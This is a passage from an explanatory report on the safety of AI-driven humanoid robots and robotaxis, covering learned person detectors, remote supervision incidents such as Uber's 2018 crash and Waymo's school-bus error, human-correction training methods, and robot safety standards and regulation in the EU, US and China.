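EHS Today's article accepts AI for navigation and planning, but argues that the system that stops a robot before it reaches a worker must follow defined, verifiable rules and work even when the AI misreads the scene. A neural network may behave unpredictably in rare situations, and nobody may be able to explain why afterwards. In a warehouse, such an error could involve a 3,000-pound (1.4-tonne) vehicle.

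NVIDIA argues that conventional protection is no longer enough once robots leave their cages. A laser scanner can reliably detect something within two metres, but it can't tell a worker from a shelf. That is acceptable for a mobile robot that stays safe by keeping away from everything. But Wise argues that a humanoid is useful only because it can touch things, and if it stopped for every nearby object, it could never take a bin off a shelf. It therefore has to recognise people, and neural networks are currently the most practical way to do that in a cluttered space.

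Performance levels were devised for parts that break at random, but a detector can miss a crouching worker when no part is broken. Engineers control ordinary design errors through strict development rules and code reviews. They can't review a neural network this way, but they can measure how often it misses people.

The required failure rate is very low. Suppose workers cross a robot's path ten times an hour and the detector overlooks one crossing in 10,000. That is one miss every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the highest failure rate allowed for PL d. A second camera helps less than it seems to because, as with other redundant channels, both can fail from a common cause. If the same network examines both images, it may make the same mistake in both. Even if only 2% of misses affected both cameras, the rate would be 20 times the limit.

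Testing alone can hardly prove that the failure rate is low enough either. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours without a failure. Digit's 65,000 hours are about 2% of that, even before accounting for the barriers. Manufacturers could test far more crossings per hour than occur in normal work, but they would then have to show that the tests represent the situations that cause misses.

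Agility measures how well its AI models perform, identifies the causes of their failures and keeps monitoring the robots after delivery for new conditions and declining accuracy. NVIDIA's monitor for unfamiliar images serves a similar purpose. Both approaches are sensible, but neither catches every error. A network can miss a person in ordinary light, in an image that resembles its training data, and NVIDIA's monitor would not flag that image.

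Whether to allow a learned detector therefore depends largely on what can happen when it misses a person. If a conventional sensor already stops the robot at a safe distance and the detector can only add stops, a miss leaves people as well protected as before, and the case for allowing the detector is strong. In NVIDIA's trailer example, a miss can do real harm because the detector switches off other protection when it finds nobody present. This use needs evidence about missed people that is as good as the evidence for the hardware the detector replaces. Digit 5 is closer to this second case, since its detector replaces a physical wall. A robot could depend less on the detector by moving slowly and limiting its force whenever it has to reach into a space where a person might be, but such limits do not prevent injury from a fall.

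A safety system that contains no AI can still miss hazards. EHS Today describes a 2018 accident at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot had operated as designed, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying.

### The lawsuit against Figure

A dispute over this layer of protection reached a US court on 21 November 2025, when Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in the Northern District of California. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

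According to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint alleges that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a human skull. Notebookcheck describes another allegation, that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash into a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel also says he prepared a detailed safety plan before a funding round and that executives then "gutted" it.

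Figure denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson said the company had fired Gruendel for "poor performance" and would contest his claims in court (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). No ruling or settlement had been widely reported by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

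## Human supervision, takeover and remote operation

After a stop circuit halts a robot, somebody still has to decide what it should do next. A running robot also needs supervision, because a learned policy can fail without triggering any alarm. A supervisor may approve the robot's plans, watch it and take over, answer its requests for help, or operate it remotely.

The most detailed public evidence about these roles comes from robotaxis and driverless trucks. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), replied with letters describing how their staff and vehicles work together.

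### Four roles for a supervisor

| Role | What the person sees | Time to respond | Who has control in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a plan (Motional) | The proposed plan and views from the car's outside cameras | No published figure; the car usually waits or moves very slowly | The car |
| Watches and can take over (Uber's 2018 test car) | The road itself, from the driver's seat | The few seconds before a collision | The car, until the person brakes, steers or accelerates |
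| Answers a request (Waymo) | The car's question and its surroundings | "A matter of seconds" on average | The car |
| Drives remotely (Tesla, as a last resort) | Live video and vehicle data | Reaction time plus the delay of the connection | The person, within limits set by the car |

When a Motional robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends an agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes around a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it finds the manoeuvre safe.

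Software passes each question from a Waymo car to a free agent, who answers it and returns to the pool rather than watching a particular car. The car stays in control, may reject the answer, and usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 its staff had used it only in training.

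A slow response to a robot's request delays the work but should not cause a collision, provided the robot can wait safely. A person watching a moving robot has a much harder job, because they must notice danger without a prompt and act before it causes harm.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

An automated car that keeps control of the driving can still act on bad advice from a remote human. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. The preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*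 (2026), does not explain the agent's mistake.

All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the senator's office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The car could check for itself whether the road ahead was clear, but the danger depended on what the bus's signals meant, and the car had referred that question to the agent.

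Designers could let one agent's "yes" keep the car waiting, but require a second agent to confirm a "no" if the car's own cameras had detected flashing lights. This would delay some cars unnecessarily and give the agents more work.

### Uber's fatal test crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

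| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
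| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Has not yet reacted |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms might make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system could check the hazard and the operator could take over.

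At the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began, and it covered about 19 of them during the pause. On that road, the car could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, but immediate hard braking would at least have made the impact much slower than the 39 mph (63 km/h) at which the car hit her.

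Even after the pause, Uber's system was not designed to brake hard if braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

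The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and concludes that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The investigators call her inattention a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Supervisors have little reason to keep watching when nothing goes wrong for long periods, so a system becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more reliable.

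The operator was the fallback controller in runtime assurance terms, and the software suppressed braking without checking that she was available. A camera recorded her face throughout the trip, but Uber did not use its monitoring tools to supervise operators effectively. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking active, phased out the pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact.

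To counter inattention in remote staff, May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and Tesla uses software to detect distraction. The letters do not say how much either measure helps.

### Turning takeovers into training data

A supervisor's corrections can also improve a robot's policy. In DAgger, the training method that counters compounding errors, the expert must supply labels without full control of the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this can make driving less safe. It also tends to make the labels worse, because people steer badly when the car doesn't respond at once.

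Their method, human-gated DAgger, gives the person full control during each correction:

1. Developers train a policy on demonstrations.
2. The policy controls the robot while a person watches.
3. When the person sees a mistake developing, they take over and bring the robot back to a good situation. A computer records what the robot observed and what the person did.
4. The person returns control to the policy. Developers add the recordings to the training data and retrain the policy at intervals.

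The policy thus learns to recover from its own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely show. In simulated and real driving, the method outperformed both DAgger and plain imitation. Human corrections are still imperfect labels. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people also act on what they remember, so they may respond differently when the same situation recurs.

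The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines corrections with reinforcement learning. Its method, RECAP, which it presents in *π∗₀.₆* (2025), also learns from the robot's own attempts, both good and bad. A network estimates the value V(o) of each observation o, meaning the total reward the robot can expect from then on. The *advantage* of what the robot did over the next N steps is

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), with n = N.

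Suppose the robot loses one point every second and is predicted to need another 30 seconds, so V = −30. Five seconds later it has a firm grip on the cup and is predicted to need 18 more, so the advantage is A = −5 − 18 + 30 = 7. If it had fumbled and was predicted to need 33 more, A would be −8. The developers train the policy with information about which actions had a high advantage, and in use they set it to produce actions of that kind.

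The robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. RECAP more than doubled the tasks completed per hour on some of the harder jobs and roughly halved the number of failures. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to humanoids that work in shops. It treats every human correction as a good example, even if the value network gives it a low score.

A robot that fails half as often still needs supervision. RECAP relies on people to judge results, correct mistakes and reset the scene after each attempt. Further improvement also takes more and more supervision, because corrections become rarer as the robot improves. If a robot needs a correction in one run out of ten, 1,000 runs yield about 100 corrections. If it needs one in 1,000 runs, the same number takes about 100,000 runs, and the supervisor has to stay alert through all of them. When a distracted supervisor misses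 a needed takeover, the method has no correction to learn from.

Robotaxi companies learn from remote help in a similar way. Motional uses plans that its remote agents have reviewed as training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. In its letter, Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. These percentages don't show whether the cars need help less often overall.

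### One operator for many robots

Suppose one operator looks after 50 robots, each of which asks for help twice an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. The operator then has 100 requests an hour and is busy for 50 minutes of it. This looks manageable, but requests arrive at random and often overlap. The standard formula for the average wait before the operator starts on a request is

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ)),

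where s is the time per request and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With s = 30 seconds and ρ = 5/6, W is 75 seconds. The real wait would be somewhat shorter, because a robot that is already waiting doesn't send new requests.

Suppose something unusual doubles the rate of requests, so that each working robot needs help four times an hour. The operator can answer 120 requests an hour, which keeps only 30 robots working. The other 20 are stuck at any given moment, and each request takes about ten minutes to resolve, including the time spent waiting for the operator. Before the rate doubled, the wait was about a minute.

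Sharing work among several operators helps when robots' requests overlap by chance. Two people who jointly supervise 100 robots roughly halve the average wait. But a larger pool doesn't help much when one event makes all the robots request help at once, just as redundant safety circuits don't protect against a common-cause failure.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in traffic for an answer.

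The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

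Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the stall an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they need to send fewer requests. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and offers fewer robotaxis when they can't keep up, which limits the backlog.

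Waymo (2026) had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Human Progress takes this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio does set an upper limit on the help they receive. Seventy agents work 11,760 hours a week between them, and the cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, so agents can't have spent more than about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. But even a few seconds of help may be crucial, and none of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles ask for it. The ratio may also have changed. By September 2026 Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas and was keeping its exact fleet sizes secret, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

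### Delay and lost connections

The delay between vehicle and staff matters most for remote driving. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and found that the companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. At Motional, data take about 300 milliseconds to reach the agent and 80 to return. Motional does not allow remote driving, but if someone drove a car at 10 mph over such a connection and needed one second to react to a hazard, the car would travel 6.2 metres before the brake command arrived. A household robot's arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 69 cm in the same time.

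Remote drivers therefore can't be responsible for the fastest protective responses. The robot itself has to limit its force, detect contact and keep its balance, and its safety filter should check a person's commands as strictly as the task policy's. It should also discard old commands, as May Mobility's system does, because an instruction to move forward may be dangerous if someone has since stepped in front of the robot.

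A remote agent may be unable to respond in time during a collision, even over a fast connection. When a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself and stopped in its lane. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A person who checks the scene before the car moves again could prevent an accident like Cruise's, in which the taxi dragged a woman it had hit. But according to Waymo's letter, its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without an agent's confirmation.

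If the connection fails, robotaxis are generally designed to pull over or stop by themselves. This works for one car, but the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios warns in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or fire. A household robot that loses contact while carrying a pan of hot oil has to be able to put the pan down safely without the operator, because freezing and letting go are both poor fallbacks.

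### Remote operators in the home

Remote operation is already part of a household product, the NEO humanoid, which the Norwegian-American company 1X sells for $20,000 or $499 a month by subscription. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that the robot would not be fully autonomous when it reached US homes in late 2026, and that operators would control it at first. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described it in October as already on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

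A remote operator of a household robot may see bedrooms, medicines, children and visitors who never agreed to be seen. Robotaxi companies can limit this problem by separating the exterior cameras from the cabin cameras. Motional's agents, for example, can see outside the car but have no access to cabin cameras or sound. A household robot's cameras cannot be separated this way, because the ones it needs for its work point at the inside of the home.

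How much a remote operator sees of a home depends on the kind of supervision. To approve a plan, an operator may need only a still image of the worktop and the proposed movement, and software could blur any faces. Remote driving needs continuous video, and blurring people in it could hide a hand that the operator has to avoid. Owners could also bar the robot from certain rooms and approve each session, but a robot that has to wait for the owner's permission can't get help quickly in an emergency.

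Learning from interventions adds to the problem, because each correction is useful for training only if the company keeps what the robot saw. Accident investigators need records too. May Mobility logs its agents' proposals, but once a session ends it does not retain the raw data streamed to them. A household robot could similarly store its commands, joint positions, contact forces and who was in control at each moment. It could delete the images after a short time unless someone reports an injury or the owner agrees to their use in training.

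## Standards, law and proof of safety

A law can require a company to keep a household robot's record of commands and contact forces so that it is available after an accident, but a standard can't do so by itself. A *standard* is a technical document that experts agree on through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A manufacturer may ignore it unless a law gives it force, a customer writes it into a contract, or a court uses it to judge whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. Because laws differ between countries, the same humanoid may need an outside inspection before sale in one country and no approval in another.

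### Industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers complete installations. The 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, the specification that sets the pain-based limits on contact. It also clarified the functional safety requirements and added robot classes, test methods and cybersecurity requirements, according to the US trade association A3 (*A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*).

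The US version, R15.06-2025, adopts both parts, and ANSI, the US standards institute, lists a third part on the use of robot cells. Robotics and Automation News reports that R15.06-2025 also replaces the term "safety-rated monitored stop" with "monitored standstill".

A3's list of changes to the standard includes nothing about learned control. A manufacturer can still apply the standard to a robot arm that runs a vision-language-action (VLA) model by treating the policy as untrusted and putting every protective function in separate safety-rated parts. The evidence then shows that the protective stop works, but not how often the policy makes a stop necessary.

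### Robots that have to balance

No existing standard fully covers a humanoid robot in a warehouse. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It applies to robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO's catalogue listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group. Publication is therefore likely around the middle of 2028, about half a year after Agility plans to start commercial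 sales of Digit 5. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the text as a European standard.

The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It also covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so a humanoid in a home is outside its scope. ISO points to ISO 13482 for such uses. That standard dates from 2014, and its revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still unpublished in April 2026.

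The tests of legged robots in a new international standard measure performance rather than safety. iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reports that they assess how well the robots move on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

### Guidance on AI in functional safety

Traditional functional safety standards cover faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Hess and colleagues describe an extension called *safety of the intended functionality*, which ISO 21448 sets out for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function isn't good enough, such as when a detector misses a crouching worker.

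The main guidance for AI in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. It is advice, so nobody can certify a robot against it. It classifies each use of AI by its role in safety and by whether engineers can show the necessary properties with existing methods. A learned detector that triggers the protective stop is part of a safety function and needs the strongest evidence. A task policy behind an independent safety filter is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for example by making the filter intervene every few seconds. The report also recommends supervision functions that keep an AI system within defined limits, which is the idea behind runtime assurance.

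Hess and colleagues break the risk of severe harm into four factors that engineers can estimate separately:

risk = R × P(critical event) × P(not controlled) × P(severe harm).

Here R is the rate of hazardous behaviour, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The product must stay below a limit that designers take from standards and regulations.

Suppose a policy outputs a dangerous movement once every 10 hours. Someone is within reach in 1% of those cases, the safety filter fails to prevent contact in 0.1% of these, and 10% of contacts cause a severe injury. The rate of severe injuries is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in 10 million hours. Safer training reduces the first factor and a better filter reduces the third.

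The failure rate given for the filter must hold when the policy errs near a person. If the same glare disrupts both the policy and the filter's camera, the filter might fail in one of ten such cases, and the injury rate would be 100 times higher. Testing the filter with randomly chosen movements would not reveal this higher failure rate.

### China's six humanoid standards

China's market regulator approved six national standards for humanoid robots in 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, planning, motion control, handling tasks and simulation testing. The perception standard is GB/T 48317.2, where the T means it is recommended rather than compulsory.

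Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from an interview with E Lei of the Beijing humanoid robot centre. The centre led the drafting of the motion control part.

| Quantity | Limit | Status within the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of the robot's own joint and posture data | At least 200 per second | Required |
| Computation of whole-body motion | At most 20 ms per cycle | Required |
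| Control cycle of the joint servos | At most 1 ms | Recommended |
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s | Recommended |

Even the required values bind only manufacturers that claim to meet the standard or have agreed to by contract. E Lei calls the figures minimums and says that a humanoid can barely move below 200 updates per second. Figure's robot, whose whole-body controller runs 1,000 times per second, would easily meet the 20 ms limit. Meeting the timing limits ensures that commands arrive promptly but does not prevent dangerous commands.

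The speed limit is the figure closest to a safety requirement, but it may not be low enough for a heavy robot. Under the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 129 kg humanoid that walks into someone's chest with its full mass can be moving at no more than 0.32 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the effective mass can be no more than about 18 kg. A light arm could stay within that, but a large humanoid would have to slow down further or stop before contact.

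Other figures in the standard measure usefulness. A robot must grasp rigid objects with one arm in at least 90% of attempts, and soft or fragile ones in at least 85%. These figures do not distinguish between leaving a cup on the table and dropping it on someone's foot.

A draft plan from China's industry ministry calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance, ethics and unique identifiers for robots (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by* (2026)). A draft standard for remotely operated robots is also open for public comment, according to Gasgoo.

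### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is compulsory and replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that it applies directly in every member state and protects consumers as well as workers. It therefore also covers household robots.

Before selling a machine, a manufacturer must assess its risks and ensure that it meets essential health and safety requirements. If the manufacturer follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has listed for this purpose, the machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

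Manufacturers carry out this assessment themselves for most machines, but an independent *notified body* must take part for six categories. According to the European Parliament's summary, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Under the Regulation, a machine that contains such a system also needs a notified body, but the compulsory inspection then covers only that system. The minutes of the EU's Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm that manufacturers in these categories must always involve a notified body, whereas makers of some other high-risk machines can avoid this by fully applying suitable harmonised standards.

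The Regulation also contains specific requirements for control systems with self-evolving behaviour:

- The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

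The risk assessment must also cover hazards from intended changes in the robot's behaviour after sale. For an image-based safety filter, the recording duty might mean storing each estimated risk, the threshold and the resulting command, so that investigators can find out why the filter allowed a movement.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers networks whose parameters stay fixed after training, which most robots use. In ordinary language, a fixed network does not evolve, so a manufacturer might conclude that it can assess a trained person detector itself. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues instead that the law covers behaviour acquired through machine learning, whether the learning happens before or after sale. This reading fits the rule's purpose, since a fixed network can also miss a person, but Intertek sells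 assessments and would gain business from it. The European Commission has published draft chapters of an official guide, but IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, warns that they may still change.

As Intertek reads the law, a notified body would have to assess a learned detector that lets a humanoid work without barriers. A VLA that folds laundry would not need this assessment because it performs no safety function, even though it chooses most of the robot's movements. The manufacturer's own risk assessment still has to cover the VLA. The law thus gives manufacturers a reason to keep protective functions out of learned components.

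### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places strict duties on *high-risk* AI systems. These systems originally included AI safety components of machines that need outside assessment, so a robot maker would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, almost none of the AI Act's duties apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

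These requirements will cover risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the Commission lists harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but the outcome depends on what the Commission writes.

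Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026) that workers will lack AI-specific protection in the meantime. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and keeps no record that would show why. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

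They are right that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data. But their claim that it contains no comparable AI-specific duties is too strong, because its rules on self-evolving systems include the recording duty missing from their forklift example. If "self-evolving" excluded fixed networks, however, those rules would not cover a forklift with one, and the objection would be much stronger. The amendment that caused the delay for machinery also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products to August 2028.

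### Workplace and product rules in the United States

No US federal agency has to approve a general-purpose robot before a company sells it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety but has no standard specifically for robots. It relies instead on general rules, such as those on machine guards and cutting the power before maintenance. It also relies on the *general duty clause* of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. R15.06 is voluntary, but OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it.

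OSHA's rules bind the employer who uses the robot. A warehouse operator that removes the barriers around a humanoid is therefore responsible for that decision, even if it has to rely on the manufacturer's account of how well the robot detects people.

For household robots, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Commission can seek a recall, and injured people can sue under state law. These rules give companies a financial reason to be careful, but most apply after a robot has reached a home. Before that, the strongest demand for evidence of safety may come from a business customer or an insurer.

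### Claim, argument and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. UL 4600, a US standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case.

Suppose the claim is that a 1.8 m humanoid in a warehouse will have sat down before anyone comes close enough for it to fall on them. As in the earlier example, it has to respond when a person is 5.3 m away. The argument holds only if the detector recognises the person in time, the safety controller commands the robot to sit, the robot does so, and the person isn't moving faster than the calculation assumes.

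| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports every person by 5.3 m | Staged approaches in different light, postures and clothing | A person who steps out from behind a shelf 3 m away |
| The safety controller reacts within 0.2 s | Timing measurements and its performance level | A delay when several alarms arrive together |
| The robot sits within two seconds without falling | Tests in mid-stride, on slopes and with full loads | A load that shifts as the robot bends |
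| People approach at 1.6 m/s or less | Measurements and rules at the site | Someone who runs |

The last column matters as much as the evidence. The shelf shows that the claim is false for any aisle with a blind corner closer than 5.3 m. A better detector cannot change this, so the operator has to change the layout, add cameras or make the robot sit sooner.

A safety case can also give false confidence if its writers set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flights must be safe. The main remedy is an outside reviewer who tries to refute each claim.

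### What a model update reopens

Robot makers may replace a policy every few weeks, and the new network can behave differently in situations that the old one handled safely. The Machinery Regulation defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protective measures. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, which include assessing the risk, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

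A planned update from the manufacturer is not automatically a substantial modification. But a warehouse operator that retrains the policy on its own recordings could become the legal manufacturer of the changed robot. If an update replaces a learned safety function that a notified body has examined, the manufacturer has to tell that body about any change that may affect the approval.

A good safety case shows which evidence an update invalidates.

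| Change | Evidence that can remain valid | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New task policy | Ratings of the stop circuit; proofs for an independent checker | Task tests, frequency of filter interventions, thresholds of failure detectors |
| New person detector | Ratings of the stop circuit; braking and sitting tests | Rate of missed people, delay and required distances |
| New whole-body controller | Tests of the person detector, if the camera's motion stays similar | Stopping, sitting and fall tests; error limits in the safety filter's model |
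| New site, same software | Hardware ratings | Assumptions about people, lighting, floors and loads |

A checker whose guarantee covers every possible policy needs no new proof if only the policy changes. A failure detector must be tested again, because a new policy that moves faster than the one used for calibration may cause many false alarms or hide real failures. Developers also have to check whether the policy shares parts with safety functions. For example, if the task policy and the person detector use the same image encoder, updating the encoder changes both.

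Replaying recorded sensor data through the new network is an easy first test, but it can't show where the new policy would have taken the robot. Finding that out requires simulation and new hardware trials, especially in situations where the old version needed an intervention.

### What accident-free hours can prove

Operating experience seems to offer a more direct proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) cites 65,000 hours of reported operation for Digit. Suppose none of those hours included a serious event. If such events happen independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

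P(0) = e^(−λT).

The 95% upper limit is the rate λ at which the probability of no serious events in T hours falls to 5%, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T. For 65,000 hours the limit is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 4.6 serious events in 100,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to establish that. At the upper limit, a fleet of 500 robots that works 3.65 million hours a year would have about 168 serious events annually.

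Showing that an event happens at most once per million hours takes 3 million hours of operation if no event occurs, about 4.7 million if one does and 6.3 million if two do.

A robot that only just meets the target, with a true rate of one event in a million hours, would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 3 million hours without an event. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one event in 28 million hours.

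Updates make the target harder to prove. The fleet of 500 could collect 3 million hours in ten months, but if the company replaces the policy every month, each version runs for only about 304,000 hours. A month without an event then gives an upper limit of roughly one event in 100,000 hours, ten times the target. The company can combine the months only if it has reason, beyond the hours themselves, to believe that the new versions are at least as safe as the old ones.

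The type of work matters as much as the number of hours. If people were within the robot's reach for 1% of the 65,000 hours, the record contains only 650 relevant hours, and the limit for those is one serious event in about 217 hours. Digit worked behind barriers, so its actual exposure to people may have been even smaller. The same difficulty arises with self-driving cars. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that proving their safety by road testing would take hundreds of millions of miles.

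### Why an accident rate is not a performance level

Performance levels limit how often a safety function becomes unable to act, and the boundary between levels c and d is once in a million hours. This differs from an accident rate of one serious event in a million hours, which counts harm to people.

A robot's injury rate can be low even when the failure rate of its safety circuits is high, and vice versa. A fenced robot whose emergency-stop contacts welded shut on the first day could still run for 65,000 hours without injuring anyone if nobody needed the stop. A robot with flawless stop circuits could injure someone every week if its detector never recognised people who crouch.

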